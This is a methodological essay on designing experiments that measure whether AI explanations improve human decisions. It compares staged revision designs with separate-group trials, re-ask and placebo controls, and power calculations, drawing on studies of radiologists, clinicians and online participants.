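The area under the ROC curve measures how well readers separate diseased from healthy cases (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The marks raised it by 0.021 compared with the separate session and by 0.015 compared with the reading just before. The main appeal of immediate revision is its precision. The 95% confidence interval was about half as wide in the second comparison (0.007 to 0.024, against 0.004 to 0.039) because readers' scores with and without the marks were much more similar within one session.

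Readers showed no sign of holding back. They did slightly better alone when they knew the marks were coming next, perhaps because they were trying to avoid mistakes that the marks would expose. Obuchowski and colleagues conclude that the two designs give similar estimates and that the sequential one can save time and money.

That conclusion doesn't fully account for the second look. The published table has a single column of aided results, apparently from readings that followed an unaided one. If so, both comparisons include any effect of the second look in the software's measured effect, and their similarity can't show that the second look had no effect. Showing that would have required a third condition in which readers looked again without the software's marks.

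### When the designs disagree

A later experiment found a large difference between the designs. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists judged 500 breast ultrasound cases, first alone and then immediately again with an AI's assessment. Four weeks later, they judged 450 of the same cases with the AI's assessment visible from the start. The radiologists' average area under the ROC curve was 0.750 alone, 0.782 when the AI's assessment came second and 0.817 when it was visible from the start. The AI on its own scored 0.865. All three radiologists did significantly better than they had alone when the assessment was visible from the start, but none did when it came second.

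Barinov and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains why they found a difference when earlier studies had not. Software that detects abnormalities mostly gives a doctor more places to look, whereas software that offers a diagnosis can contradict an opinion the doctor has already formed, and the doctor may resist it. If they are right, this matters a lot for experiments with explanations, which nearly always concern a diagnosis or a choice.

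The evidence for it is thin, though. Only three radiologists took part, and all of them did the sequential readings first, so by the second session they had practised on the same cases and seen the AI's assessment of every one. In the second session, they read the remaining 50 cases without the AI. Comparing their accuracy on those cases with their accuracy a month earlier would have given a rough measure of the effect of practice, but Barinov and colleagues used those cases only to measure consistency. Some of the researchers also worked for Koios Medical, a company in this field.

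The radiologists agreed with their own ratings from four weeks earlier at between 0.53 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of ratings put the cases in the same order. With the AI visible from the start, two different radiologists agreed with each other more, at 0.62 to 0.75. This ordinary inconsistency makes the effect of an explanation harder to detect when people revisit cases after a delay.

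Some researchers now combine the two approaches. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays alone and then with one version of a detection program. A month later, they read them alone again and then with another version. The researchers acknowledge that they did not statistically control for repeated exposure or reading order. Comparing the two unaided readings could provide part of that check, since any improvement between them can't come from marks on the screen at the time. But the comparison can't show how much a second look helps immediately after the first.

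Immediate revision seems the better starting point for measuring what an explanation adds. Its main weakness is the extra attempt, which a control group can account for. The inconsistency a washout introduces can only be averaged out with more people and more cases.

### Asking again with nothing new

The most direct remedy is a re-ask control. Everyone decides alone, then decides again after seeing the AI's prediction. At stage 3, participants are randomly assigned to see either an explanation or the same screen as before, and everyone answers the question again. Both groups have had the same number of attempts, the same practice and the same exposure to the AI's answer. Those who still disagree with the AI are equally stubborn in both groups, apart from chance. The difference between the groups is therefore the effect of the explanation on people who are answering again, which is 3 points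 in the opening example.

If the control group's screen just repeats the question, people may find it odd and suspect a mistake, more than they would if they saw an explanation, which gives them an obvious reason to look again. That would raise the control group's switch rate and make the explanation's effect look smaller. Telling both groups in advance that every question will come up again should help.

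It is harder to decide how long the control group should spend on the case. Spillner and colleagues found that people took about 1.9 times as long over their final decision with highlighted data as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with a text. If the control group can click straight through, the comparison will include the effect of this extra time. That is fine for studying what happens when a company adds explanations to its software, since reading takes time there too. A study of whether the reasons themselves persuade people should make the control group look at the case for equally long.

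Researchers can randomly assign each case separately and reveal the assignment only after the stage 2 answer. The FDA suggests something similar for sequential reading. A random fraction of cases gets no aided reading, and doctors learn which ones only after committing to an unaided answer, so they can't safely hold back effort on that answer. But the doctors don't read those cases a second time, so this precaution doesn't account for the effect of the extra look. Asking the question again on those cases would address both problems.

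Assigning each case separately is efficient, because every participant serves in both groups. The drawback is that experience with explanations on some cases may change how people behave on others. Wang and Baiocchi show how this biases the result, using several simple models of people receiving algorithmic advice. One of them, applied to explanations, looks like this:

effect of an explanation on the current case = b + h × (share of earlier cases with an explanation)

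Here *b* is the effect of the first explanation a person sees, and *h* is how much that effect grows as the person gets used to explanations. The growth depends on the share of past cases that came with an explanation. (In the full model, recent cases can count for more.) Suppose *b* is 3 percentage points and *h* is 4. If software explains every case, the share approaches 1 and the effect becomes 7 points. If a coin toss decides whether each case gets an explanation, the share stays around one half and the experiment measures about 5 points. That estimate is correct for software that explains a random half of its predictions, but no software on the market works that way.

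The simplest solution is to assign explanations by person rather than by case, so that each person always or never gets one at stage 3. Wang and Baiocchi propose a more complex design in which some people always have the support, some never do, and others start or stop at randomly chosen points. Comparing people who get their first explanation on case 10 with people who have had one on every case shows how much habit matters by then. The decisions people make after their support stops show whether the experience has left them better or worse at deciding without it. This design needs a larger sample, because a series of 15 cases requires 30 different schedules and a sample of 30 would put only one person on each.

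### Explanations with nothing in them

A re-ask control doesn't show whether people respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence. To find out, researchers need a placebo that looks like an explanation but contains no useful reasons.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, based their placebic explanations on an experiment in which people waiting to use a library photocopier were asked to let someone go first. For a small job, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when told the person was in a rush, and 93% when told the person had to make copies.

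Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a mock diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones and ten got placebos, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten who got real explanations and nine who got placebos. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody without an explanation chose it, but four people with real explanations and four with placebos did.

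With ten people per group, the difference between none and four could be chance (p is about 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). The placebo also had some content, since it told people that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. They may have been responding to this promise, which has no equivalent in "because I have to make copies".

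A placebo explanation can also make people less willing to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them "bogus" explanations that sounded plausible but were not faithful to the AI's reasoning. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with a bogus explanation than when it came with none. If a placebo makes people suspicious, a real explanation will seem effective by comparison even if its content has no effect.

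Eiband and colleagues recommend a placebo explanation as a baseline, possibly alongside a group with no explanation. The no-explanation group matters because without it, a researcher can't tell whether the real explanation helped or the placebo did harm. With all three groups at stage 3, the difference between the placebo group and the group that is only asked again is the effect of seeing something presented as a reason, and the difference between the real-explanation and placebo groups is the effect of better content.

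### Changing the order, or showing everything at once

Rotating the order can remove the effects of practice and time without a re-ask group. Half the participants judge the cases with the plain prediction and return a month later to judge them with explanations. The other half do the reverse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an explanation adds 3 points to accuracy and a month's delay and practice add 2. The first half improve by 3 + 2 = 5 points between sessions. The second half lose the explanation but gain from practice, so they change by −3 + 2 = −1. Half the difference between the two changes is the effect of the explanation:

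(5 − (−1)) / 2 = 3 points

The calculation assumes that people who lose the explanations decide as if they had never seen any. But someone who has learned from an explanation which features suggest melanoma may keep looking for those features. The second half would then do better than expected with the plain prediction, and the estimate would be too low. For the same reason, rotation doesn't work in an immediate revision, because people who see the explanation first can't then answer as if they hadn't seen it.

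Alternatively, researchers can drop the separate explanation stage and randomly assign people to see either the prediction alone or the prediction and explanation together. Everyone answers once afterwards. This comparison gives the 4-point effect in the opening example. Nobody gets an extra attempt, and people see the explanation before they have rejected the prediction. But it can't show whether an explanation changes the mind of someone who has already rejected the AI's answer. Running these two groups alongside a staged group and a re-ask control fills all four cells of the table and shows whether adding the explanation later weakens its effect.

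### 9% against 6%

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study with a re-ask control looks only at people who still disagree with the AI after seeing its prediction. Of those who then see an explanation, 9% switch to the AI's answer. Of those who are only asked again, 6% switch. The researchers can attribute 9 − 6 = 3 percentage points to the explanation, because the other 6 would have happened anyway. Without the control, they would have credited the explanation with all 9.

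Detecting those 3 points takes a large study. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of remaining disagreements needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.09 × 0.91 + 0.06 × 0.94] / (0.09 − 0.06)² ≈ 1,200

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the significance level and the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The second bracket measures the random variation in switch rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference to 1.5 points would roughly quadruple the required sample.

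The study would need 2,400 cases in which a surgeon still disagrees with the AI after seeing its prediction. In the actual study, 35 neurosurgeons made 759 complete sets of judgments, and only 100 of those sets included such a disagreement. At that rate, 2,400 disagreements would take about 18,000 sets, or 730 surgeons reading 25 scans each.

Even 730 surgeons are too few if each surgeon gets only one version of stage 3, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of relevant answers per person and *r* is how strongly those answers resemble each other. With 3.3 remaining disagreements per surgeon and an assumed *r* of 0.2, the factor is 1.46 and the study needs nearly 1,100 surgeons. Researchers can reduce that number by choosing cases on which people often disagree with the AI, but the result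 will then apply to those cases and not to a normal day's work.

Suppose a small study splits 100 remaining disagreements evenly between the two groups, and the explanation raises the true switch rate from 6% to 9%. On average, 4.5 people will switch after the explanation and 3 after the bare repeat. The study has less than a one in ten chance of a significant result. If the observed rates were exactly 9% and 6%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to 13 percentage points. That range includes no effect, some harm, and a tripling of the switch rate, so it would be a mistake to report that "the explanation had no effect."

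A small study can still help answer a practical question. Three extra switches per 100 remaining disagreements would change about 4 in 1,000 of the neurosurgeons' decisions, and some of those switches would be to wrong answers. A hospital might reasonably decide that explanations are worth paying for only if they get at least 15 in 100 of the people who still disagree to switch. An interval with an upper end of 13 points rules out an effect that large, even with only 50 disagreements in each group.

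## How the staged results compare with each other and with separate-group trials

The table lists the change at each step, in percentage points of accuracy unless stated otherwise. An asterisk marks a significant change in accuracy at the explanation step.

| Study | Participants and task | Explanation | Time between stages | After the prediction | After the explanation | Confidence after the explanation | Re-ask control |
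|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues (2024) | 35 neurosurgeons, tumour grade | Heatmap | None | +5.2 (+3.6 among those who finished) | +0.8 (+0.5) | Not reported | No |
| Chanda and colleagues (2024) | 116 clinicians, melanoma | Named features, outlined region | Two weeks or more | +6.1 | +0.9 | +0.26 out of 10 | No |
| Chanda and colleagues (2025) | 76 dermatologists, melanoma | Named features, outlined region | Two weeks or more | No unaided stage | +2.8* | Not recorded | No |
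| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians, fetal age | Similar past scans | A day or more | Error down 7.8 days | Error down 1.4 days | +0.06 out of 5 | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | 27 students, visual puzzles | Heatmap or written rationale | None | +12.8 | −1.0 | +0.20 out of 5 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 108 online participants, meals | Six kinds of aid | Unclear | 17% of answers changed | 1 to 39% of answers changed, depending on the aid | Not reported | No, though one arm came close |
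| Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues | Legal workers, contracts | Highlights or similar contracts | None | No unaided stage | 11 answers corrected, 18 spoiled | Not reported | No |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 clinicians, breast ultrasound | Probabilities, location, confidence areas | Blocks of ten images | Significant rise | +0.5, −7.3*, −6.8* | Not reported | No |

The last row is a loose fit, because those clinicians never revised an answer they had given after seeing the prediction.

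Accuracy followed much the same pattern in all the studies where people first decided alone and could then revise. Seeing the prediction clearly improved accuracy, while seeing the explanation changed it by an amount usually too small to distinguish from zero. The agreement between studies is less convincing than it would normally be, because none of them had a re-ask control. If answering again adds a point of accuracy, it could have done so in every study.

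Reliance rose slightly at the last step in the three clinical experiments with comparable figures. Agreement with the AI went up by 0.4 percentage points among the neurosurgeons, 2.4 in the 2024 melanoma study and 3 in the fetal-age study.

Confidence rose in all three experiments that recorded it, but not by much. In the puzzle study, Cohen and colleagues measured how consistently the three stages ranked in the same order across students, from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (the same order for everyone). Consistency was 0.70 for accuracy and only 0.13 for confidence (p = 0.029), so the confidence of many students can't have followed the average pattern. The test covers all three stages at once, so it doesn't establish that the explanation step raised confidence.

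Trust rose slightly in one staged experiment and fell slightly in another. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This correlation is compatible with the mixed staged results, but it doesn't show whether explanations change decisions.

### Used-car prices: more accurate, but no better at spotting mistakes

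Separate-group trials avoid the problem of repeated answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings from photographs and specifications, with the AI's verdict on screen from the start. Three car experts determined the correct answers.

The AI was GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. It judged each car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. The researchers picked listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time. They randomly assigned 60 people to each of four displays:

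| | Accuracy | Accepted correct verdicts | Rejected wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Photo and specification verdicts added | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.4% |
| Written explanation added | 63.9% | 71.9% | 40.0% |
| Both added | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, which increased accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The result is borderline. Mishra and colleagues' preregistered one-sided test gave p = 0.025, but the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00 to 1.33.

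People with explanations did better mainly because they accepted more of what the AI told them. Acceptance of correct verdicts rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, and acceptance of wrong ones from about 60% to 62.3%. For any AI, the effect on accuracy is:

change in accuracy = share of advice that is right × rise in acceptance of right advice − share that is wrong × rise in acceptance of wrong advice

Here the gain in accuracy is 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 points. An explanation that made people accept both right and wrong verdicts 4 points more often would still have raised accuracy by 2 points with this AI. With an AI that was right half the time, the same explanation would not have changed accuracy. Every group also scored below the 75% that someone would have scored by accepting every verdict.

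Mishra and colleagues found no significant evidence that explanations helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Explanations multiplied the odds of accepting a right verdict by 1.26 and a wrong one by 1.10. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first effect to the second, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.8 to 1.6, so a moderate improvement in discrimination is still possible.

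When the separate photo and specification verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts matched, so agreement in this experiment was no evidence that the advice was correct. People seem to have treated it as confirmation, even though both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

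### Persuasive writing: more reliance, no gain in accuracy

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an explanation matters. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course, and half predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold. Within each task, 40 people saw only the AI's prediction, and three groups of 40 also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in March 2025. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

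The researchers expected more persuasive text to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Reliance differed between the groups (p = 0.03), but only the neutral explanation raised it significantly above its level with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive text had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. It also slowed their decisions, even though timing began only once the whole text was on screen.

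Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This could cancel the benefit of accepting more correct predictions. If, hypothetically, 70% of predictions are right, and an explanation raises acceptance by 3 percentage points when the AI is right and 7 when it is wrong, accuracy doesn't change.

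The result is compatible with the used-car trial. Over 20 yes-or-no decisions, luck alone gives people's scores a standard deviation of about 10 points. With 80 people per style across the two tasks, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.5 points, so it would probably have missed a gain of 3 points.

### Fact-checking with the evidence one click away

The third trial, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open language model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. Participants either used the verdict or chose to "do more research". All of them could open the two documents the AI had used, without leaving the page.

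One group read an explanation of the verdict. A second group read why the AI was more or less certain, for example because the documents conflicted. The third group read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | Restatement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
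| Share of people who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Reliance did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.164), and there was no sign that either explanation improved discrimination. Warren and colleagues also found no effect on confidence or trust. But people who got an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, presumably because the explanation had already summarised them.

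On average, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. In the used-car trial, the figures were 72% and 61%. Access to evidence may explain some of the difference, but no group went without it, so this wasn't tested. Choosing "Do more research" is also easier than declaring the AI wrong, because it doesn't commit a person to anything.

Early in piloting, participants judged whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The explanations might have had even less influence with the original task.

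### Mazes: when checking is easier than solving

An earlier series of experiments did find that explanations reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

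In the first experiment, with 340 people, the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how much effort checking takes. A person can solve the maze, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. A small maze is so easy to solve that a highlighted path saves little effort. In a large maze, checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is much easier than searching for the exit. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task.

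Written directions through a maze ("left, up, right") are tedious to trace. People who got them overrelied on the AI more than people who saw the path, and about as much as people who got no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

In another experiment, people overrelied on the AI less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, a check that always leads to the right answer is worth an average of ten cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. It's not surprising that fewer people checked at the lower rate.

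The finding for large mazes is solid, since the bonus experiment replicated it with 114 new participants. The claim that the benefit grows with difficulty is less certain. On the scale of the statistical model, the estimated reductions were 0.16, 0.92 and 1.74 for small, medium and large mazes, but the intervals for medium (−0.31 to 2.08) and large (0.89 to 2.76) overlap heavily, and the researchers did not test the difference between them. They recruited the written-directions group after the others, so participants were not assigned to explanations entirely at random.

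A bigger limitation is that the path is an unusually good explanation, because if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI's answer is correct. A neurosurgeon can't check a grade this way with a heatmap, which can look sensible even when the grade is wrong.

Effects may also differ between people. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of the individual prediction reduced overreliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among those who do. Vasconcelos and colleagues had looked for a similar interaction in the large mazes and found none.

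### The average over many trials

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in a meta-analysis. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) The results are in standard deviations of people's scores:

| Comparison | Average effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
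| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies with low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

In the used-car trial, the standard deviation of people's scores was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is about one point. The better studies suggest an effect of half a point. Studies with a high risk of bias had an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations, so poor methods probably explain part of the apparent benefit.

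Haag compared explanations that show which features mattered, explanations that give similar examples, and explanations that describe what would have changed the prediction. The effects of the three types did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). None of them closely matches the free-text rationales in the 2026 trials. Haag also pooled accuracy, not reliance, so the average doesn't measure whether explanations made people follow the AI more often.

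### Which reasons the evidence can separate

*Design.* Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several kinds of support, so its average of about one point comes from separate groups. That is well within the range for the last step of the staged experiments, which changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.8 points, excluding the breast ultrasound study. This suggests that the choice of design doesn't greatly change the average result for accuracy. Staged experiments could still be biased, because the benefit of another attempt and the stubbornness of those who still disagree could cancel each other out.

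Confidence rose in every staged experiment that recorded it, but Warren and colleagues found no effect on confidence in their separate groups. People may become surer by answering again, which would explain the difference, but one trial on a different task is weak evidence.

Reliance is harder to compare because separate-group trials don't record a first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates it using a control group that works without AI. Suppose 40% of unaided people disagree with the AI on a case, compared with 25% of those who see its advice. The estimated acceptance rate is (40 − 25) / 40 = 37.5%. The three 2026 trials had no unaided group, so they can't provide this estimate. They can show that explanations raised agreement with the AI, but not what share of the people who would have disagreed with it accepted its advice.

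The best evidence on task and type of explanation comes from experiments that varied them deliberately. The maze experiments suggest that the benefit depends on how much work an explanation saves. Wang and colleagues compared text with argument maps and showed that the better format for one task can be the worse one for another. Haag's null result for explanation types is compatible with both findings, because a format that helps in one task and harms in another can average out to no effect.

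The idea that explanations help more when they take less effort to check also fits the 24-point gain from GPT-5's rationales on law-school questions, where reasons are fairly easy to check. But nobody measured that effort, and it would be easy to explain almost any result this way afterwards. For a fair test, researchers would have to measure how long people take to verify each explanation, then predict which ones will help before running the main experiment.

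The effect of explanations also depends on how accurate the AI is. Someone who becomes equally more willing to accept right and wrong advice will gain accuracy with an AI that is right 75% of the time and lose it with one that is right 40% of the time. Explanations can therefore improve accuracy in one trial and reduce it in another, even if people responded identically in both.

*Statistical power.* Many of the differences between studies may need no other explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, a separate-group trial needs:

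n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.09² ≈ 1,900 people per group

The used-car trial compared 120 people who saw explanations with 120 who did not. If the true effect were 0.09, a trial of that size would reach significance about one time in ten. Most such trials would then report null results, and the few positive results would exaggerate the benefit.

Haag's analysis gives some support to this view. Chance didn't explain about half the variation between the 68 comparisons of AI with and without explanations. After Haag removed the five most unusual results, that share fell to 15%, and the average effect barely changed. Removing outliers always makes the remaining results look more alike, so this doesn't prove that they share one small effect. But it does mean that a difference of two or three points between two ordinary trials is poor evidence that one task or format is better than the other. The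 law-school gain and the drop in overreliance in large mazes are too big to dismiss this way.
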